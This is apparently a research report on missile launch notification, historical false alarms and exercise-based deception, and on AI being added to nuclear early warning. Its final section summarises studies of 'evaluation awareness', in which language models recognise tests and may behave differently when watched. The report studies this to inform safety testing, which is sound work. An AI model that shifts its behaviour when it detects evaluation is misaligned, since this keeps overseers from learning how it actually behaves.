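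For armies in Europe the main instrument is the Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last revised in 2011. Other agreements cover missiles elsewhere:

| Agreement | What a state must announce | To whom | How long ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | The other party | 24 hours |
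| US-Soviet exercise agreement, 1989 | One major strategic exercise with heavy bombers a year | The other party | 14 days |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Land exercises in Europe with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | All OSCE states | 42 days |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | All subscribing states | No fixed minimum |
| Indian-Pakistani agreement, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | The other party | 72 hours before a five-day window |
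| Russian-Chinese agreement, 2009 | Launches with a range over 2,000 km in listed directions | The other party | 24 hours to 30 days |

Several of these agreements have important gaps. The Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers only if an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 for their joint exercise Zapad in 2017, while Western estimates were several times higher. If the troops taking part get no advance warning of an exercise, the state does not have to announce it until it starts. The Russian-Chinese agreement lets each side leave two launches a year unannounced. It also covers only launches roughly towards the other country, although Alberque and colleagues point out that the newest missiles can reach a target from the opposite direction.

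A state that fires a missile over the high seas normally publishes a danger zone to warn pilots and sailors, but it need not disclose that the danger is a missile.

### What still works after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped exchanging data under it in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). On the day it expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement Concerning the Expiration of the Russia-US New START Treaty* (2026) declared both parties free of all obligations under it.

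The 1988 agreement is separate, and it survived. On 3 March 2026 the United States test-fired a Minuteman III missile from California. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, confirmed that Washington had given notice, according to C4 Defence (2026), and B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) quotes him as calling the 1988 agreement "working". This is good evidence because Ryabkov spoke for the side that received the notice and would have had good reason to complain if none had come. The evidence for Russia's notices is weaker. Alberque and colleagues infer them because neither government has accused the other. In November the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Russian officials had restated their commitment to launch notification.

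Some warnings probably lapsed with New START, which had its own rules on announcing test launches and deployments. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, Ryabkov would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every launch that New START had covered, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023).

Public evidence about the 1989 exercise agreement mostly concerns its legal status. Alberque and colleagues quote the State Department's 2025 view that the agreement remains in force without New START, and they report that both sides have used it regularly. But the governments keep the notices confidential. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia held large strategic exercises on 21 May 2026, although it usually holds them in autumn. Because the agreement requires only one announcement a year, Russia could have held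 these exercises without notice and still complied by announcing a later one.

Russian and Belarusian troops also rehearsed the use of shorter-range nuclear weapons that month. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, said they had carried out "the delivery and transfer of nuclear munitions" to the units that would fire them. Cold War analysts could hope that real warheads would leave their depots only before a war. If Gerasimov meant real warheads, such movements are now a much weaker sign that war is coming.

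The other agreements are in mixed condition. Russia and China have extended their agreement to December 2030, but its terms keep all notices secret. The Hague Code has 145 subscribing states, but China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are not among them. Russia suspended its notices under the code in 2008, complaining that the United States sent none, and the United States began sending them in 2010. Outsiders cannot tell whether either country sends them now. The Vienna Document is the weakest agreement because Russia has withheld its yearly data on its forces since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Belarus still invited foreign observers, including US officers, to the Zapad exercise of September 2025.

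On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) called this routine annual training and reported that China had notified "relevant countries in advance". The State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details, according to *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026). Both statements can be true, since China has no launch notification agreement with the United States and no rule requires it to give a set number of hours' notice.

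The quarrel led 41 governments, including the United States, to issue the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026, published by Finland's Foreign Ministry), which calls for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches. Russia, which already gives Washington that much notice of its missile launches, dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no commitment on launches.

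A state may give notice of a real strike as well as a test. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well* quotes Ryabkov as saying that Moscow had notified Washington shortly beforehand under their existing agreements. The Kremlin's spokesman put the warning at 30 minutes. The Americans could learn from the notice only that the missile was not meant for them.

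### The rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and US scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified about thirty governments weeks earlier, including Russia's, but nobody told the crews of Russia's warning radars. Forden writes that the rocket looked to them like a US Trident missile that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device for consulting his commanders and reviewing the situation.

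Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack, which seems too strong. By his own account, the rocket flew away from Russia, and the Russian satellites that watched US missile fields around the clock must have shown no attack from there. Yeltsin's use of the device shows that the alarm reached him, which is serious, but not that he was close to giving an order. The satellites were only partly reassuring, though, because they watched missile fields on land and Tridents are launched from submarines.

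The notice of the Norwegian research flight was accurate and early, but it failed because a diplomat had it and the radar operator who saw the rocket did not. Nobody was responsible for matching the notice to the radar track in the few minutes available. The 1988 agreement has a better channel for notices, but it is for US and Russian missile launches and did not cover this flight.

Losing a notice can be worse than having no notification system. Suppose that an attacker would never announce a launch, and that honest states announce 99 tests in 100. An operator who sees an unannounced launch should then think it a hundred times less likely to be a test, relative to an attack, than if nobody announced anything. A missing notice therefore becomes more alarming as the system becomes more reliable. The Russian-Chinese agreement allows notice to be withheld twice a year. This may be an advantage,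 because it gives a missing notice an innocent explanation, but it also makes the agreement less informative.

After the scare, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share warning data around the clock on launches detected by each side's sensors. It never opened because of disputes over missile defence, money, liability and taxes.

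Forden thought the centre would have achieved little anyway. Pentagon officials admitted to him that in 1995 it would only have helped to pass on the notice Norway had already issued. But passing on the notice was what failed in 1995, so this is a better argument for the centre than he allows. His stronger objection is that Russia would never believe that the United States would report its own attack. A Russian officer could use American data to explain a strange object, but would still need Russian sensors to rule out an attack.

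### Egypt's autumn manoeuvres

In 1973 the Egyptian army openly scheduled its exercise Tahrir 41 for the first week of October. At 2 p.m. on 6 October, the troops who had gathered for it crossed the Suez Canal and attacked the Israeli forces on the other side. Syria attacked in the north at the same time.

Egypt had prepared the deception for months. Saad el-Shazly, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his memoir *The Crossing of the Suez* that Egypt had called up reservists and sent them home 22 times since January. On 4 October it conspicuously released 20,000 more. Most of its own soldiers believed they were on an exercise. Chaim Herzog, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in *The War of Atonement* (1975) that 95 per cent of captured Egyptians had learned they were going to war only on the morning of the attack. Israelis listening to Egyptian military radio on 5 October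 would therefore have heard soldiers talking sincerely about manoeuvres.

Israeli intelligence saw the build-up in detail but attributed it to the exercise. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, traced this mainly to a belief, which officers called "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel. Egypt had massed troops that spring without attacking, which seemed to confirm the belief. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had partly mobilised the army at great expense, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had predicted that there would be no war, and Zeira's standing rose as a result. President Anwar Sadat later described the spring scare as part of the deception, though he may have planned an attack and postponed it.

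At least one officer saw that the exercise might be camouflage for an attack. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence analyst at the southern command, argued this in papers on 1 and 3 October, but his superior did not send them on. On 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union hurriedly flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. An ally would have little reason to do that for an exercise. Zeira's staff could not explain the flights, yet still rated war as unlikely.

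Israel also had secret listening devices inside Egypt, which were something like NORAD's direct line to the sensors. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), argues that Zeira kept them switched off to avoid discovery and let Elazar believe that they were working and had picked up nothing. If he is right, Elazar was wrongly reassured. Zeira has disputed this account.

The government finally acted after an Egyptian informant warned the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service in London the night before the attack. Israel began to mobilise its reserves only on the morning of the attack, a few hours before the crossing.

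### Allied Resolve, February 2022

In January 2022 Russia began moving troops into Belarus, some from its far east, for an exercise, Allied Resolve, that was to run from 10 to 20 February. Alexander Fomin, a Russian deputy defence minister, told foreign attachés that troop numbers would stay within the Vienna Document's limits. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian combat troops, more than three times the number at which the document requires notice.

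The document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity from another state, which must reply within 48 hours. Ukraine and the Baltic states made such demands. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia did not reply. On 15 February Moscow announced that some units near Ukraine were returning to their bases, and the next day Belarus's foreign minister promised that no Russian soldier would remain after the exercise. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops would stay, and four days later they drove south towards Kyiv.

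The exercise did not fool the US and British governments, which had warned publicly for weeks that Russia might invade. In late January US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, a sign that KGB officers had looked for in Western capitals forty years earlier. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. French intelligence looked at much the same troops and doubted that they would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. Israel's analysts had made a similar mistake in 1973, when they relied on a theory of what the enemy could sensibly want.

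The exercise probably harmed Ukraine most by hiding the direction of the attack. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, in a 2022 study for the British defence institute RUSI, found that Ukraine had expected the main blow in the east and had left Kyiv thinly defended, so Russian troops north of the city outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. They also found that secrecy hurt the Russians, because many of their units learned of their real task only hours before they crossed the border and were badly prepared for it.

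### Why twenty-two harmless call-ups prove so little

An attacker can hold exercises that end peacefully so that observers come to expect the next build-up to be an exercise too. Ukraine had this experience in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops on its border, declared the exercise over in April and withdrew some of them.

Each harmless call-up makes the next seem less likely to lead to war, and Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of this effect. If an analyst starts with no idea how often call-ups lead to war, then after *n* harmless ones the estimated chance that the next leads to war is 1/(*n* + 2). After Egypt's 22 call-ups, that is one in 24, or about 4 per cent.

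The rule assumes that each call-up has the same unknown chance of being real, which is reasonable for storms or machine faults but not for an enemy with a plan. Suppose the analyst began the year thinking there was a one in ten chance that Egypt had already settled on an attack in October. Egypt would have held the same 22 harmless call-ups first whether it had that plan or was only training, so they cannot help tell the two apart, and in October the chance is still one in ten. Only a sign that an exercise would not produce, such as the Soviet flights, could change it.

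Even a 4 per cent chance of attack would have justified mobilising if a surprise attack did more than 24 times the harm of a needless mobilisation. But by this reasoning the defender has to mobilise every time the attacker does, and few countries can afford to call civilians away from their jobs 22 times in nine months. The attacker also pays for its call-ups, but they give its troops practice they need anyway.

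### What a notice can do, and what an inspector can add

Between honest parties, advance notice lowers the risk that a drill will be mistaken for an attack. It is most useful for missile launches because it tells the other side specifically what to expect. A radar crew expecting one missile from a known area to a known patch of ocean will quickly notice a second missile or a wrong turn. A false notice would also gain an attacker little, since it would put the other side's sensors on watch at the right time. The main weakness is that one notice may cover several launches. Alberque and colleagues warn that the Indian-Pakistani agreement allows this within a five-day window, which could feed fears that a surprise attack will follow a test.

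An exercise notice predicts only that troops will be in a certain place for some weeks, which is equally true of an invasion force until it attacks. A dishonest state can use the notice to encourage observers to mistake real preparations for a drill, since it gives them an innocent explanation for everything they are about to see. Such notices are still useful. Without them, every large exercise in Europe would look as suspicious as a secret one, and most states that announce exercises do send their troops home afterwards.

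Observers and inspectors can help establish whether a manoeuvre is only an exercise by comparing the number of troops with the number announced and looking for things that an exercise does not need, such as large stocks of live ammunition or field hospitals with fresh blood. The Vienna Document obliges each state to accept three inspections a year, each by up to four people for 48 hours. That is very little for a country of Russia's size, and a host can refuse. In January 2022, according to Latvia's defence ministry, Russia turned down a Latvian inspection near the Belarusian border because of the pandemic. A refusal at such a moment is some evidence that a manoeuvre is more than an exercise, but it is weaker evidence than an inspector's count, since other states had also suspended visits during the pandemic.

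Inspectors cannot detect an attack order that a president has not yet given. An inspector at Egypt's front line on 3 October 1973 would have met soldiers who sincerely said they were on an exercise, but would also have found more bridging equipment and ammunition than an exercise required.

Limits on what troops may do are easier to check than their intentions. Belarus had given an end date for the Allied Resolve exercise, and anyone with commercial satellite photographs could see on 21 February that Russian troops were still there. This gave Ukraine three or four days' warning. A rule that kept large exercises 200 kilometres from a neighbour's border, or limited them to a few days' ammunition, would have exposed a breach weeks earlier. For the same reason, a government that wanted to keep the option of attacking would be unlikely to agree to such a rule.

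## Where is AI entering warning and response, and what could it change?

In early 2022 the US, British and French governments watched much the same Russian troops but disagreed about what the troops would do. Armed forces now want AI to do more of this interpretation, in missile warning as well as in intelligence. So far, most of the AI in missile warning is older software, and newer kinds are mostly in research or procurement. It is unclear from public reporting whether any US nuclear system includes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists.

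### What is in use and what is planned

The programs that recognise missile launches today apply rules that people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how these programs identify a launch and its trajectory from satellite or radar data and pass the result to operators, who check it. Such a program is easy to test because it always gives the same output for the same input, but for the same reason it will respond to a perfect imitation of an attack as it would to a real one.

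NORAD also uses a system called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, a process engineers call sensor fusion. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems.

Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples, is at an earlier stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile.

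The most ambitious US plan is a request for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to respond. DIU wants software that combines radar and sensor feeds, satellite images, live video and classified reports into a constantly updated account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. Each result should come with a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. The software should also send its results directly to automated command systems, and its alerts should work whether an analyst decides, a person only supervises, or the whole process is automatic.

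Modern AI may take years to reach the nuclear part of the system. The Federation of American Scientists reported that much of the US nuclear command network was too old to run it, and that the government had no agreed guidance for judging proposals to add it. Conventional forces are adopting it faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool built from software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

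China has infrared satellites and large radars that would let it fire back before enemy warheads land. It is not publicly known whether AI helps interpret their data, but Chinese military researchers have published several designs for it. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite military papers, including work from a missile test complex, that use AI to combine measurements from several sensors and judge whether an object is a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm rule of dual phenomenology. They infer this mainly from what Chinese journals discuss and leave out, which is fairly weak evidence about a secret launch procedure, and they say that high confidence is impossible.

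Even less is public about AI in Russian missile warning. Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the Cold War and follows fixed rules. By most accounts, it lets a crew in a deep bunker send launch orders if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership fails. Simulated missile tracks alone would not meet those conditions, though simulated explosions might.

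AI is also entering indicator-based warning, which the KGB attempted with RYaN. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing programs "could be and often are applied" to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports to find signs of rising tension, but they name none. A machine can watch for many more signs than KGB officers could, but a longer list also produces more reports of innocent activity. If 20 signs produce two such reports a fortnight, 2,000 signs would produce 200 at the same rate. But a machine is also much better than a KGB station at counting how often each sign appears in ordinary weeks and during exercises, a count that RYaN lacked.

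### The promises cover the decision to launch

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar statements, so Russia is the only one of the five major nuclear powers that has not made one.

The US defence act for the 2025 budget year has a related provision. It makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages "from command authorities", and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. Those messages travel from the president to the forces. The provision does not mention warning data, which travels towards the president.

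The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general in December 2024 and one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications a year later. The second is more relevant to early warning because nuclear command, control and communications includes warning systems. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against the second one.

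US Strategic Command has made the strongest stated commitment to human involvement. In a 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Taken literally, "informing" includes missile warning. But the promise doesn't cover what that person must be able to see, so an officer who reads a machine's conclusion and passes it on would satisfy it.

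The United States would have kept every one of these promises on 9 November 1979, because people made all the decisions that morning and no machine came close to launching a missile. Even so, the simulated attack appeared at four command posts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says more generally that it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on assessments produced by AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the consensus on human control has drawn attention away from the risk of false confidence in the information leaders receive.

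### Detectors that learn from invented attacks

A machine-learning program needs examples to learn what an attack looks like. Real data exists for single test launches and for salvos of shorter-range missiles, such as those Iran has fired at Israel. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of intercontinental missiles at once, so developers have to simulate that case. DIU lists the ability to generate or use synthetic data among the features that would count in a bid's favour.

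A program trained this way may be more likely to raise the alarm for a leaked simulation than for a real attack. Suppose it has learned ten features of simulated attacks and raises the alarm when at least nine are present. Each feature appears in 95 per cent of new scenarios from the same simulator but in only 70 per cent of real attacks, because the enemy uses decoys and unexpected routes, and real sensors are noisier than simulated ones. If the features are independent, the program detects 91 per cent of simulated attacks and 15 per cent of real ones. Its developers can test it only on simulations, so they would measure only the 91 per cent rate.

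This is an inference, since nobody has publicly documented such a failure in a missile detector. The underlying weakness is well documented in other uses of AI, where programs often do worse when conditions differ from their training data. Nobody knows how large the drop in performance would be in a missile attack. Developers can reduce it with data from real launches, because each missile in a mass attack would still burn and fly much like a missile in a test. They would still have to guess the timing, the number of missiles and the enemy's countermeasures.

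Retraining can cause the same problem more slowly. DIU wants the software to store several years of data and to support retraining while in service. If the archive includes unmarked exercises, the program will learn from them as if they were real. Seeing attack patterns that were never followed by an attack could teach it to dismiss those patterns when an attack is real, which is the real-as-drill error. DIU asks for provenance in its description but does not mention exercise data.

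### One verdict from many sensors

In November 1979, officers could check the display against the sensors because the two were separate. A single picture that combines data from several sensors is easier to use, but if it replaces the separate displays, officers can no longer see when one sensor's data conflicts with the rest.

Suppose that in a crisis the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any sensor reports. A satellite then reports a mass launch, which it would do by mistake one time in a million. The radars, which would miss a real attack one time in ten, detect nothing. A fusion program, which combines the sensor readings, multiplies the odds by a million for the satellite and divides them by ten for the radars, giving 100 to 1 in favour of an attack. An officer who sees only the resulting "99 per cent" would not know that the radars have not confirmed the launch. Under dual phenomenology,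 which requires confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, the lack of radar confirmation is enough to withhold the alert.

The arithmetic is sound, but the one-in-a-million figure covers only the satellite's own mistakes. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has put test data on the satellite's line, its report can multiply the odds of an attack by at most about 10,000, and the same calculation gives roughly even odds. Designers who think of this problem can allow for it in a fusion program, but they would have to estimate how often test data gets onto a live line, and the best public evidence is a handful of accidents from 1979 and 1980.

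Richter and Tom object to the Chinese research because they worry that officers with minutes to decide will accept a confident combined verdict and not wait for two separate systems to agree. They acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working when a sensor fails. They would be reassured by evidence that China runs a separate assessment for each type of sensor, or that it treats the fused result only as advice.

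NORAD's Pathfinder and DIU's request show that fusion is spreading. There is no documented case of fusion hiding a disagreement between sensors during a real alarm, so the danger here is again inferred. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that some experts at a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 participants said using AI to combine early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error.

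### A summary without the word "exercise"

An obvious use for language models is to condense the many messages that reach a command post. Exercise messages usually carry their status label at the beginning and end, apart from the content, so a model that extracts the main events could omit it. Suppose an exercise produces 1,000 messages, each message is summarized three times in succession, and each summary has a 99% chance of keeping the word "exercise". About 30 messages would arrive without it. A summary that combines exercise reports with real ones could also attach the label to a real event.

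There is no public record of a model dropping an exercise label in a warning system. In two incidents in 2026, however, related information was lost before it reached people who were about to act on it.

That spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at a special operations command had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air, according to an excerpt from CNN's report in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked into the report's origins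 only just before the operation. When they discovered the chatbot's part in it, they called the operation off.

The account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. If the account is accurate, the report passed from the analyst to the boarding party without its readers learning that a chatbot had supplied the central fact. The false claim about the cargo did not come from exercise data, but a sentence from an exercise could be passed along in the same way.

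The other incident is the strike of 28 February on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi presents it as an example of what happens when people rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. But investigators found two main failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Someone missed an analyst's note that identified the building as a school, and military data systems were not connected to each other. So a vital label was lost in a fast targeting process, but the findings do not show that AI lost it. The Decoder adds that the military hopes AI will close such gaps, and a program that searched every note on a target might have found this one.

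### Agents that act before anyone reads the label

Automatic systems have acted on false warnings many times. In 1979, NORAD's computers forwarded the test attack to other command posts with no human decision, and in 2018 most Hawaiian broadcasters' equipment automatically relayed the false alert. No public case involves an AI agent, so what agents would add to the danger is inferred.

They would add speed. In November 1979, the first doubts about the false attack arose within 60 seconds. By then, a system that met DIU's five-second limit could have sent a dozen successive versions of the attack to other machines, and a system that took two seconds could have sent thirty.

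Agents would also make the consequences of a false warning harder to foresee. NORAD's computers sent the warning to a fixed list of recipients, so engineers could determine exactly where a false message would go, both beforehand and afterwards. An agent chooses its next steps based on what it has read. Given a report of an attack, it might point satellites at a new area, reserve communication channels, draft orders or ask other agents for target options. The Federation of American Scientists reported that experts at its roundtable already found AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult.

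None of those steps would launch a missile, but some would be visible abroad. A foreign intelligence service would then see real preparations triggered by a simulated attack, much as Soviet observers may have detected NORAD's fighters and the president's aircraft in 1979. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that states would assume the worst about each other's AI and might believe a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believed this would have more reason to fear a rival's automated exercise than one run by staff officers.

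### Trusting a confident machine

People often accept a machine's advice even when better evidence is in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, and experiments have documented it, though not for nuclear warning. In one of the best-known studies, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, students on a simple simulated flight watched gauges and responded to certain readings. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

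When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without any aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

In a warning centre, the gauges correspond to the direct sensor data, and the aid corresponds to a fused verdict. The percentages would not apply there, because the students worked alone with nothing at stake, while warning officers have long training and discuss every serious alarm with other command posts. But airline pilots made the same kinds of error in an earlier study by the same group, so training does not remove the bias.

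Recent work suggests that chatbots have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found what they called "cognitive surrender": users of language models put less and less effort into checking answers, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that chatbots' agreeable manner gives people false confidence in what they already believe. Such a system could reinforce an officer's suspicion that an alert was real, or that it was a drill. Over-trust therefore makes officers more likely to mistake a drill for an attack, or an attack for a drill. Which error a model would encourage depends partly on whether it tends to treat situations as tests.

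### The case that AI prevents false alarms

Most false alarms have natural or technical causes, and there is a good case for using AI to identify these. Agahi describes how a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches, monitor the sensors for unusual readings that suggest a fault, and combine data from several sources faster than people can. However, Agahi cautions that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that a program may lack.

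The known false alarms give a rough test of these ideas. The table separates a program that examines only the suspicious report from one that compares it with other information available at the time.

| False alarm | Examining the report alone | Comparing it with other information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979: rocket body falls out of orbit | Might have worked, from the object's speed and altitude | Would have worked, with the other radars |
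| 9 November 1979: test scenario on live displays | Would have failed, because the scenario imitated a real attack | Would have worked, with the direct sensor data |
| 5 March 1980: simulated target at a Californian radar | Would probably have failed, since the radar's own software took it for real | Would have worked, with the fact that the radar was not yet in service |
| 3 June 1980: faulty chip | Would have worked, because the numbers jumped without any pattern | Would have worked, with the displays at other command posts |
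| 25 January 1995: Norwegian research rocket | Doubtful, because it resembled a Trident missile | Would have worked, with Norway's notice |

Comparison would have exposed all five false alarms, including the two that began with simulated data. A machine could have made each comparison in seconds, without tiring or skipping a step. This is the strongest argument for AI in warning. But ordinary software could also have made most of these comparisons, and NORAD installed some such software after 1980. In 1995, the radar crew did not know about Norway's notice, and even a sophisticated program at the radar would not have had that information.

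Several Chinese analysts expect AI to improve warning data, separate real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions. Richter and Tom, who report this optimism, suspect that China prefers a technical solution because political safeguards would slow its response. Some Chinese experts are more cautious. One writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. It found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while US military analysts worried more about false alarms. The difference matters because designers can make any detector miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms.

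A filter that removes natural false alarms would increase the share of the remaining alarms that are simulated. Suppose a filter had stopped nine in ten of the 78 possible threats that NORAD discussed in 1979 but let through the one convincing simulated attack because it matched the pattern of a real one. Officers would have faced about nine alarms that year instead of 79, and one of them would have been simulated. Having fewer alarms should make officers take each one more seriously, which is good if the attack is real, but it would also make the simulated attack more believable unless the filter could check whether a test was running.

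AI could plausibly give commanders more time, but the benefit depends on how they use it. In November 1979, software that compared the sources in a few seconds could have saved most of the six minutes that the command posts needed. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that AI could instead leave commanders with less time, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and an enemy with the same tools will also act sooner. One panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued that delay itself helps to prevent escalation, since it gives governments time to talk to each other. AI could both speed up analysis and create pressure to decide sooner, so commanders would gain time overall only if they kept their old deadlines.

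## Can AI models tell a test from reality?

A language model in a warning centre might judge for itself whether the data it receives is real. Current models often flag that they may be in a test, and they are sometimes right. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that covers both a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to assume it is in one. They study it because a safety test reveals little about a model that behaves differently when it detects the test. In a warning centre, such a model could mistake a real attack for an exercise, or an exercise for a real attack. The studies so far used chats, coding, hacking exercises and games, and none tested a military warning system.

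### Asking the model, reading its reasoning, probing its activity

The most direct method is to show a model the record of an exchange between a user and an AI system and ask whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the user wanted a useful result or a measurement of performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

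A model that called everything a test would get more than half of these records right, so simple accuracy would be misleading. Li and colleagues instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so the best would misorder about one in nine pairs of test and real records, and the weakest about one in four. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. In a similar study in 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues got 0.83 from their best model, below a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

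The models made errors in both directions. Six models judged real coding sessions and called them tests in about half of their answers. In another part of the study, three recent models judged records of actual tests and were right more than 83 per cent of the time on some of the benchmarks. The two figures come from different questions and models, so they cannot be combined into one error rate. If a model calls half of all real sessions tests, its verdict of "test" can at most double the odds that a session is one, even if it never misses a test.

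The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 per cent of certain software and office tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but answered yes for more than 89 per cent when asked whether they came from a benchmark. One task included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Two other models treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work is also reviewed.

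Real sessions in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the work looked more real to every judge than sessions with other models. Li and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to the style of the models' replies, since the users' requests were much alike. A summarising program's writing style might therefore make a warning report look more or less like a test.

Another method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, compares this rate in safety tests and in ordinary use. A much higher rate in the tests would suggest that the model can recognise them. But the report cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

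Reading a model's reasoning and questioning it afterwards can give very different estimates of how often it recognises a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave hacking exercises to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In 2 per cent of runs, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have given it the idea, so the true rate of recognition probably lies between the two figures.

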